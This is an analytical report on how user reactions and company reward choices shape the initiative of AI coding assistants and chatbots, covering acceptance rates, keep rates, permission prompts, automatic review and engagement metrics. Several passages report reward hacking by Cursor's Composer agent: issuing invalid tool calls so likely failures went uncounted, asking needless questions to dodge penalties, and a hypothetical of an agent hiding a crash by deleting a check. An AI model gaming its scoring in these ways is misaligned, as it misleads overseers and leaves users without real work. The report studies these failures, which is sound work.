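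For writing tasks, participants preferred CollabLLM to an ordinary Llama model that just produced drafts. This counts against a general rule of trying first, because drafts are about as easy to undo as anything an assistant makes, so writing should suit that approach well. However, the Llama model didn't label its assumptions or offer alternatives, and a more capable model might have guessed better.

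A wrong guess can also waste time, even if every change is reversible. An agent might work for three hours on the wrong interpretation when asking would have taken ten seconds. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that some mistakes made with tools can't be reversed at all. In its own system, the agent tries a tool first and asks the user a specific question if the call fails because information is missing. This works well for a booking tool that rejects a request without a date, but if the agent makes up a date, the call succeeds and nothing prompts it to ask.

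## What do coding assistants learn from edits that users keep or reject?

Coding assistants mainly learn to judge when an edit is worth making. Their judgment depends as much on how the company scores a rejected edit as on what users do. In the best-documented cases, user signals made the assistant hold back more. This happened twice at Cursor, once intentionally and once by accident.

Programming suits this kind of training because users react to nearly every edit, while chatbot users rate responses far less often. GitHub Copilot suggests code as the programmer types. The programmer either accepts a suggested line or keeps typing, which counts as a rejection. The company can also check whether an accepted line is still there a few minutes later. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues matched survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users to their usage records in *Productivity Assessment of Neural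 Code Completion* (2022). Over four weeks, the average respondent saw about 1,870 suggestions and accepted about 500.

### What acceptance rate measures

GitHub built the original Copilot to maximize its acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub put this rate at 27% in early 2022. They also measured persistence, the share of accepted suggestions that stay in the code. For a typical user, 64% of accepted suggestions were unchanged after 30 seconds. After ten minutes, 46% were unchanged and 76% were at least mostly unchanged.

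Programmers who accepted a larger share of Copilot's suggestions tended to feel more productive, with a correlation of 0.24. The share of accepted suggestions that were still unchanged after ten minutes didn't correlate with feeling productive, though it might seem the better measure because a suggestion that is accepted and then deleted has only wasted time. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough draft to tinker with can be more useful than a correct but obvious line. That's plausible, but the correlation with acceptance rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation between users, and people who feel productive don't necessarily finish sooner.

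A coding assistant can also raise its acceptance rate without becoming more useful, which matters more once a company trains on that rate. Suppose programmers accept 27 of 100 suggestions, and the tool starts to show each suggestion in two halves. The programmers accept the first half of the same 27 suggestions, then see the second half and accept that too. The tool has now shown 127 suggestions and had 54 accepted, so its acceptance rate has risen from 27% to 43%, but the programmers end up with the same code. Ziegler and colleagues warned about this trick and advised against using acceptance rate as the only measure of quality.

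Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, tested whether a model trained on acceptances would score fragments of code above complete solutions. They trained it on Copilot records to predict which suggestions programmers would accept, then used it to score correct solutions to 164 Python problems, each cut off at every possible point. When the model's input included at least one line of the existing solution, the highest-scoring version ended within the first fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was only the first token, a word or piece of a word. This pattern disappeared when the input contained only a description of the task. It may also partly reflect the short suggestions that Copilot was already showing.

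Accepting a suggestion doesn't always mean approving of it, either. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), an earlier study by the same team, found that programmers often accept a suggestion first and check it afterwards, which inflates the acceptance rate. What they are doing at the time also matters. In data from 21 programmers, a model that used only automatic records predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time, compared with 84% when the researchers added the programmer's current activity, such as thinking or looking something up.

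GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company eventually began to optimise for accepted and retained characters as well as acceptance rate, because a heavy focus on acceptance rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Its new model raised accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote overly long completions and padded them with comments, which GitHub then penalised.

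Acceptance rate and the number of retained characters can push an assistant's initiative in opposite directions. Acceptance rate is a ratio, so a company can raise it by withholding suggestions that users seem likely to reject. Rejected suggestions don't reduce the total number of retained characters, so a company that maximised only that total would have reason to make its assistant suggest more code, more often.

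### When is a suggestion worth showing?

A suggestion costs the programmer the time to check it and any wait while the model produces it. If the programmer accepts it, it saves the difference between writing the code and editing the suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues show that a suggestion saves time on average only if

probability of acceptance > (checking time + waiting time) ÷ (writing time − editing time)

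If checking a suggestion takes 5 seconds, waiting for it 1, writing the code by hand 30 and editing an accepted suggestion 6, the threshold is (5 + 1) ÷ (30 − 6), or a 25% chance of acceptance. The researchers couldn't estimate checking time well, so their filter hid suggestions with a low predicted chance of acceptance. One setting of the filter would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions in past records from Microsoft programmers, who had rejected 91.3% of the hidden ones.

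Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the filter would have doubled the acceptance rate, from 22.5% to 45.6%, but they expect the second figure to be too high. Subtracting the accepted suggestions that the filter would have hidden gives about 38%. Those suggestions make up a fifth of everything the programmers accepted, and a company that looked only at the acceptance rate would miss this loss.

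Cursor put a similar trade-off into the training of Tab, its tool for predicting a programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

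0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so showing it beats silence only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

Cursor sets that threshold by deciding how many rejected suggestions one accepted suggestion is worth, while user signals teach the model how likely an acceptance is. If an acceptance adds a to the reward and a rejection subtracts b, making a suggestion raises the expected reward when the probability of acceptance, p, is above b ÷ (a + b). If a and b were both 0.5, the same user choices would train Tab to stay silent unless a suggestion had at least an even chance of being accepted.

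Copilot had earlier used a separate model that scored each moment on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to avoid bad suggestions, releasing a new version and collecting users' reactions to it every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

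GitHub has published similar figures for Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature much like Tab. The table's last column multiplies the two changes to estimate how many suggestions users accepted, assuming both are relative changes.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | about +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | no change |
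| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | about −4% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | about +1% |

In the last three releases, users saw roughly a fifth to a quarter fewer suggestions and accepted almost as many as before. User signals clearly favoured restraint in these cases, with little loss of useful help. They don't always do so, because a better model can justify more interruptions. In the April release, users saw more suggestions and also accepted a larger share of them.

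Cursor reached this result by training Tab directly on acceptances and rejections. GitHub reached it by acting on complaints that the feature showed too many suggestions. It added training examples in which the right response was to do nothing, and raised the threshold for showing an edit. It then used A/B tests to choose among candidates, and rejected nearly thirty over one summer before the November release. Other developers had asked for a tool that jumped in immediately and all the time, and GitHub chose a default that it thought would suit most people.

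### Training Composer every five hours

Composer takes on larger jobs than Tab. The user describes a change, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor turns reactions to one version into the next:

1. It collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. It converts what users did into reward signals.
3. It adjusts the model's parameters accordingly.
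4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to look for serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because this kind of training works best on responses from the version being trained. Responses from an older version make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test involving Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, confidence intervals or starting rates, which matters most for the follow-ups. If 5% of requests had led to a dissatisfied follow-up before, a 3.13% reduction would bring that down to about 4.84%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a small drop, Cursor would need roughly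 300,000 independent requests in each arm. It may well have had that many, but readers can't check without the sample sizes.

For comparison, Cursor had earlier tested a tool that lets its agent search code by meaning. The tool raised the share of agent code that stayed in users' projects by 0.3% overall and by 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files. By that standard, 2.28% is a respectable gain for one round of improvements.

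The faster responses may explain part of the improvement, since people are probably more patient with an assistant that makes them wait less. The results also don't measure initiative. Users may have kept more edits because the edits were better, because Composer attempted fewer risky ones, or because it made smaller changes. To distinguish these explanations, Cursor would need to publish how often each version made edits, how large the edits were and how often it asked a question.

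### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid a bad score without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the instructions by which an agent reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Those failures then never counted against it.

Training can encourage a response that it leaves out, because a model's probabilities for its possible responses add up to 100%. Each time training penalises a failed attempt, attempts at similar tasks become less likely and other responses become more likely. Here the alternative was a broken call, which training never penalised. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

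The other method was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which the edit-based part of the reward didn't penalise. Suppose a kept edit scores 1, a rejected edit scores −1 and a question scores 0. If the user has a 40% chance of keeping the edit, making it scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so asking is better. At 80%, making the edit scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so it is better than asking.

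This is the same rule that Cursor gave Tab, but with a threshold of 50% instead of 25% and a question in place of silence. It is also partly what the company wanted, since Jackson and colleagues say that Composer should ask when a request is ambiguous and avoid over-eager editing. The reward should have led Composer to ask about doubtful edits and make the rest, but an unspecified quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.

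Cursor hasn't explained the quirk, but a small change to the example can have much the same effect. If a kept edit earns only 0.05 and a rejected one still costs 1, editing beats asking only when

0.05 × p − (1 − p) > 0

which requires p to be above 95%. Few edits are that safe, so Composer would ask nearly every time. Now suppose that the company also charges 0.5 for each question. Editing is then better whenever p is above 48%, and edits become common again, although users' opinions of them haven't changed. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise how often Composer edited, without saying how.

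A fixed penalty for each question would discourage useful questions as well as evasive ones. A company could avoid this by crediting a question if the user keeps the edit that follows their answer, much as Zhang and colleagues scored questions by the answers they led to. The company would need to trace a kept edit back to a question asked several messages earlier.

The episode shows that user signals can make an assistant less bold. Reactions to bad edits pushed Composer towards asking, and Cursor's engineers then pushed it back towards doing the work. Someone who saw only the later version might wrongly conclude that users had rewarded its readiness to edit.

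### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking a greater risk but also harder to get away with. The risk is greater because the model can exploit a flaw anywhere in how Cursor collects data or turns it into a reward. Cheating is harder to get away with because real users want their work done and will react badly, whereas in a simulated coding task a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads "by definition" to a better model.

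Both of Composer's tricks worked because the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Broken tool calls and needless questions probably annoyed users, but Cursor discarded the examples with broken tool calls, and the edit-based part of the reward didn't account for needless questions. Users' annoyance could have corrected Composer only if Cursor had counted it. Jackson and colleagues report that monitoring exposed the excess questions, and they don't mention any complaints from users.

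Simulated training also has more protection against workarounds than the argument suggests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a project. In one, the model used a leftover cache file to work out how a deleted function had been declared. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct part of someone else's software. Cursor found both workarounds with automated monitoring tools, so it had evidence besides a higher score. In a real project, the user might even want the model to recover lost information from a cache.

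Feedback from real users works best against cheating that they can see and that affects something the company measures. If an agent claims to have fixed a bug and the program still crashes, the user will probably say so or undo the edit. But if the agent hides the crash by deleting a check that the user never looks at, the user keeps the edit and it earns a good score. Frequent releases help Cursor correct a mistake within hours, but they also let a flaw in the reward reach users several times a day.

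### Does code that stays in a project work?

Kept code is better evidence of success than a thumbs-up, because the user has to keep working with it. Cursor measures this with its "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's changes still in the project after fixed periods. But how long code lasts also depends on who checked it. In another analysis, Cursor found that people accepted agents' edits at a rate about 6% higher for each standard deviation of experience. Senior developers may write better requests or have a different threshold for accepting code.

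Many people no longer check edits at all. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports Cursor figures showing that the share of developers who let agents create commits (saved sets of changes) without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in one month. As more people do this, a kept edit becomes weaker evidence of what they think of it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen to such measures when output rises quickly. The study followed 802 developers at a software company and nearly 200,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging it into the project. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year.

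| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The 2.09-fold increase includes the effects of company-wide changes. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted AI tools, relative to coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly.

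A stable revert rate looks reassuring, but it depends on how many changes are bad and how many of the bad ones people notice:

share reverted = share that are bad × share of bad changes that someone notices

People would revert 2% of changes if 3% were bad and they noticed two-thirds of those, but also if 4% were bad and they noticed only half. Human review has fallen, so the second case is plausible, though automated reviewers may have caught some of what people missed.

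The evidence on bugs is mixed. The number of pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6 times and the number that added features grew 2.1 times, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old defects or for new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they say their checks don't show the value of the added code.

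Open-source projects may check AI-assisted code even less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in the projects it studied, most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned none of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

Code can also work without contributing to anything people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

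| Output | Level relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. New apps had become more common overall since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, hadn't increased in any of the four marketplaces. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users.

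This doesn't mean that most of the extra code was bad. Somebody still has to review it, combine it with other work and decide what to release, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that more code is a poor substitute for that effort. In their model, if 1% more code by itself raises output at the next stage by 0.5%, even unlimited code can raise that output by only 26% without more human effort. The lack of extra use could mean that the new apps were poor or that people hadn't found them yet. The study relies mostly on public projects and doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves.

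Cursor can observe whether an edit lasts an hour, but a release or a download is harder to train on because it may come months later and depend on thousands of other edits. A model trained on kept edits therefore learns to write code that users leave alone, whether or not the project needed it. Jackson and colleagues expect some improvement as agents take on longer jobs, because users will come back every few hours and judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That would give Cursor fewer but more informative signals, if users still look at the result.

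## Does usage data lead to fewer permission prompts and longer unattended work?

Companies that make coding agents have cut many permission prompts, and several have published usage data to explain why. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That August the company made automatic review the default on its individual and team plans, which changed the product's design but not the model. There is less evidence for longer unattended work, and most of it comes from a tiny share of sessions.

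Permission prompts are easier to remove than clarifying questions. The product's software triggers permission prompts by rule, so a company can remove them by changing a setting, whereas the model usually decides when to ask a clarifying question.

In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, GitHub Copilot has separate modes for skipping permission prompts and for working unattended. Bypass Approvals approves the agent's actions automatically but leaves its questions for the user to answer, according to Microsoft's description, quoted in Visual Studio Magazine (2026). In Autopilot, the agent approves its own actions and works until the task is complete (GitHub, 2026).

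### The argument from approval rates

A permission prompt changes what the agent does only when the user refuses. If users approve 97 prompts in 100, those 97 only slow the work down. Visual Studio Magazine (2025) reports a Copilot user's complaint about clicking "Continue" like "it's my full-time job". Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, replied by pointing to an experimental setting for automatic approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives a related reason for auto mode: frequent prompts stopped people from starting a large task and walking away.

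*How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier reported an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic hasn't explained the difference. Both figures leave out prompts that users had already switched off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

The companies also argue that fewer prompts are safer, because people who see too many stop reading them, a problem Anthropic and Cursor call approval fatigue. Both responded with sandboxes, restricted environments in which an agent can work freely and needs approval only to reach files or websites outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in internal use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that sandboxed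 agents at Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

Automatic review goes further, because a separate model judges the risky actions in the user's place. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate how this works at OpenAI with 10,000 actions by its coding agent, Codex:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval;
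- 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval;
- the reviewer allowed 713 of those and refused seven;
- Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after three.

Three interruptions instead of 720 is a 240-fold reduction, in line with OpenAI's overall figure of about 200.

OpenAI's strongest argument for automatic review is that some users would otherwise have no review at all, and it holds regardless of the approval rate. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits or write rules that allow far too much. Anthropic's figures on switched-off checks suggest that there are many such users.

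### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and the API. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish but sees API traffic only as separate actions, so its figures on working time and experience come from Claude Code.

Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users joined and others went back to work after the holidays.

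The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. It suggests that heavy users also came to trust the agent, gave it more ambitious tasks and benefited from improvements to the product. Automatic review did not contribute, since Anthropic launched it only in March 2026.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, versus 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

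That may be right, but few people reach 750 sessions. The approval data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who got that far before Anthropic published in February had averaged about five sessions a day. These users may have wanted to supervise the agent less from the start. Interruptions also rise partly because users on automatic approval have to interrupt the agent to stop it, when they could previously have refused a prompt. The increase therefore doesn't show that experienced users supervise as closely as before.

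Claude also stops on its own to ask users questions, apart from the product's permission prompts. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for these stops, the most common, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Only 11% were to request approval or confirmation before an action. Removing permission prompts could therefore leave most of Claude's own questions in place, although Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

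Anthropic's staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models can handle more independence than users give them. But models improved during those months, and a better model needs less correction, so the figures don't show that the same model would have done as well with less supervision.

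### What a high approval rate can mean

Users may approve nearly every prompt because the actions are safe, because they trust the agent, or because they have stopped reading them, and the approval rate can be the same in each case.

Automatic reviewers are a useful comparison because they examine the thousandth request the same way as the first. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it gets. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, so it passes about 96%. A 97% approval rate among people is therefore not in itself a sign of carelessness. The comparison is rough, because the agents ask about different things and a reviewer can be too lenient. In OpenAI's tests, its reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behaviour.

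It is harder to tell whether developers who approve an action trust the agent or aren't paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. They may have expected to catch any problem when they reviewed the code, but a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't.

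For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. People checked agents more or less closely depending on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues advise companies not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. Similarly, a developer who approves everything just before a deadline may not want fewer prompts the following week.

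Anthropic has the most direct evidence that people approve things they shouldn't. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic review, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

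The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on. Some may not have understood what they were approving. Others may not have cared much, since the test environment contained none of their own files. Developers might pay more attention when a command could damage their company's database.

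The prompts may also be part of the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, with little explanation of its effect. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. A company that saw only a high approval rate couldn't tell whether to show fewer prompts or write clearer ones.

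### How a 99% approval rate can hide a prompt's value

Imagine an agent that shows 1,000 permission prompts. Each takes the user 15 seconds, so together they cost 250 minutes. Ten of the proposed actions are harmful. Nine would each take ten minutes to repair, and one would destroy a week's work, or 2,400 minutes. Users approve all the harmless actions, and we can vary the share of harmful ones that they catch:

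| Harmful actions caught | Approval rate | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 2,490 minutes |
| 13.6% | 99.86% | 339 minutes |
| 5% | 99.95% | 125 minutes |
| 0% | 100% | 0 minutes |

Users who catch every harmful action approve 99% of the prompts, and the prompts' benefit to them is about ten times the burden. All of that benefit comes from the 1% they refuse, and 96% of it comes from a single prompt. Users who approve everything without reading have an approval rate only one percentage point higher. A 99% rate doesn't distinguish careful users from careless ones, because someone who refuses ten prompts at random has the same rate and will probably miss all ten harmful actions.

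The second and third rows use the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment. At 13.6%, the prompts still save slightly more time than they take, but at 5% they do not. A reviewer that caught 89% would save 2,216 minutes and take almost none of the user's time.

The case for replacing prompts therefore depends on how many harmful actions each method catches, and the approval rate adds little to that case. If a company removed the prompts without replacing them, users in the first row would lose the full 2,490 minutes. Most of that loss would come from one event in 1,000, which a short product experiment could easily miss.

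### Do people pay more attention to fewer prompts?

Developers of these tools reply that asking less often can make people more careful when it matters. Gomes and McPeak want agents to act freely when the stakes are low and slow down before a consequential step. With fewer prompts, users would have more attention for each one.

The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports this, but attention was poor even before people had seen many prompts, which suggests a limit. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts, so they evidently engage with some requests. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while they have little reason to prefer an alternative to a command that runs a test. The higher rejection rate for plans therefore doesn't show that users would notice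 a dangerous step in one.

Asking people to decide less often can also make protection worse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues had one group of participants set standing rules for categories of consequences before a simulated day of agent actions. They report that, across 113 participants, these rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving approval to automated review. The rules required fewer decisions, but people had to decide before they knew what the agent would do.

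Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor have published how much their features reduce interruptions and how well their automatic reviewers perform. They don't report how well users judge the remaining prompts, which is the subject of the developers' reply. A company could test that reply by repeating Anthropic's experiment with one group that sees every prompt and another that sees only the few an automatic reviewer forwards to them.

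The published evidence does support the claim that automatic review can catch more than a typical person clicking through prompts. Among flagged sessions from May and June 2026, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those approved manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic's claim that auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests has the same weakness.

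The evidence is less favourable for careful users. In an earlier test on 52 real overeager actions, auto mode missed 17%, or about nine. With so small a sample, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. It still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to systems that companies run their business on.

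A new default applies to careful and careless users alike unless they change it. Some companies let users or administrators keep permission prompts. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that users can still choose to approve every action, and GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators stop employees from skipping prompts. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own code but returns to manual review when the work affects other teams.

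Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted safeguards as well as fewer interruptions. The survey asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. A sandbox keeps an agent bounded whether or not anyone reads the permission prompts.

The new defaults will also make later usage data harder to interpret. When Claude Code asked about most actions by default, users had to choose to turn on automatic approval, which was some evidence of what they wanted. Now Claude also acts without asking for new users who never open the settings.

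## Do engagement metrics favour assistants that speak or act first?

Engagement metrics can favour assistants that speak or act first, especially when a company counts the people who respond to an unrequested message but not the people it annoys. Proactive features give users a reason to open an app when they otherwise might not. But companies have published few results for these features. OpenAI reportedly postponed one during an emergency push to improve ChatGPT. Experiments with programmers provide better data. In one, an assistant that interrupted more often got more clicks, but far fewer people preferred it.

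### When is it worth speaking first?

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how software should decide whether to act first. An interface is mixed-initiative if either the user or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program his team at Microsoft Research added to the Outlook email software. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

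The best choice depends on that probability and on how good each outcome is for the user. Suppose an assistant notices that a spreadsheet formula seems to leave out some rows. The user may want it repaired, or may have left the rows out on purpose. Horvitz scores outcomes from 0 to 1, and the scores here are invented:

| The assistant | User wants the repair | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
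| repairs the formula | 1 | 0 |
| asks first | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| stays silent | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With these scores, silence is best when the probability that the user wants the repair is below 25%. Asking is best between 25% and 75%, and repairing the formula is best above 75%. Each threshold comes from comparing two neighbouring options:

threshold = loss if the user doesn't want it ÷ (that loss + gain if the user does)

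Compared with staying silent, asking loses 0.2 if the user doesn't want the repair and gains 0.6 if they do. Asking is therefore better on average when the chance that the user wants the repair is above 25% (0.2 ÷ 0.8). Cursor's reward for Tab follows the same rule, and training with it led the tool to make fewer suggestions.

The threshold depends on what the user is doing. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted question might score only 0.4, so the assistant should be at least 40% sure before it asks. If the user is in a hurry, going without help they want may be worse than usual, which lowers the threshold.

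Horvitz also wanted wrong guesses to do little harm. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of picking a date. If the user ignored its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

Microsoft's Office Assistant, better known as Clippy, is a famous early failure among proactive assistants. It offered help based on what people were doing in their Word documents. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) calls the experience of using it "less than ideal" and says many proactive assistants failed because they couldn't do what users expected, often due to simple models or prewritten messages. An assistant that guesses badly and helps little should seldom speak unprompted. A better language model guesses right more often and gives more useful help, so it can justify more interruptions. A company could therefore have good reason to make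 its assistant more proactive even if it didn't care about engagement.

Engagement metrics can also wrongly lower the threshold for speaking first if they leave out the harm of unwanted messages. Suppose a company counts only how many users reply when the assistant speaks first. Users who didn't want the message don't reply, so the count is the same as if the assistant had never bothered them. The loss in the formula is then zero, which makes the threshold zero. By the formula, the assistant should then speak however unlikely the user is to want it.

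Annoyance lowers daily return only if it is strong enough to keep people away. The message can also raise the figure directly. If 40 of an app's 100 users open it on a typical day, a morning notification that gets two of the other 60 to open it increases daily use by 5%, even if neither finds anything useful.

### What have companies reported?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025 for mobile users on its Pro plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), Pulse does research without being asked, based on the user's chats, feedback and connected apps such as a calendar. OpenAI argued that a chatbot that only answers is limited by what people know to ask for and always leaves the next step to them.

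ChatGPT Pulse gave users five to ten cards a day, each with more detail on a topic of interest. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025), each card also offered "possibly an excuse to begin a conversation". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Pulse is here* describes the feature as "meant to keep you chatting" and leaves readers to decide whether it is "chatbait". These are journalists' interpretations of Pulse's purpose, and they don't show whether it made anyone chat more.

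OpenAI later announced that it would retire Pulse within 14 days and direct users to scheduled tasks, which can also produce a daily briefing. Its help page *ChatGPT Pulse* reports "strong engagement with tasks" after they were added to Pulse. The company gives no figures and doesn't compare the tasks with the original cards. It also says it learned that proactive features are most useful when they are personalised, lead to action and let the user steer.

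If that account is right, users' reactions favoured a more restrained kind of initiative. With a scheduled task, the user agrees to the job once, and the assistant then does it repeatedly without a new request. Pulse also saved users from asking every morning and let them say what they found useful, but it could research topics they had never requested.

Meta reported a 2.1% rise in engagement after its characters began sending unrequested pictures, though other improvements in that release may have contributed. Press reports in 2025 described another Meta plan, Project Omni, for chatbots that message users first. The leaked plan may indicate what Meta hoped to achieve, but it isn't evidence of how users responded.

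### How retention became a goal at OpenAI

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial. Until then, OpenAI had judged its researchers' demonstrations by whether they impressed people, and some of his colleagues asked why it would matter if people used them. By April 2025, when OpenAI released HH, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

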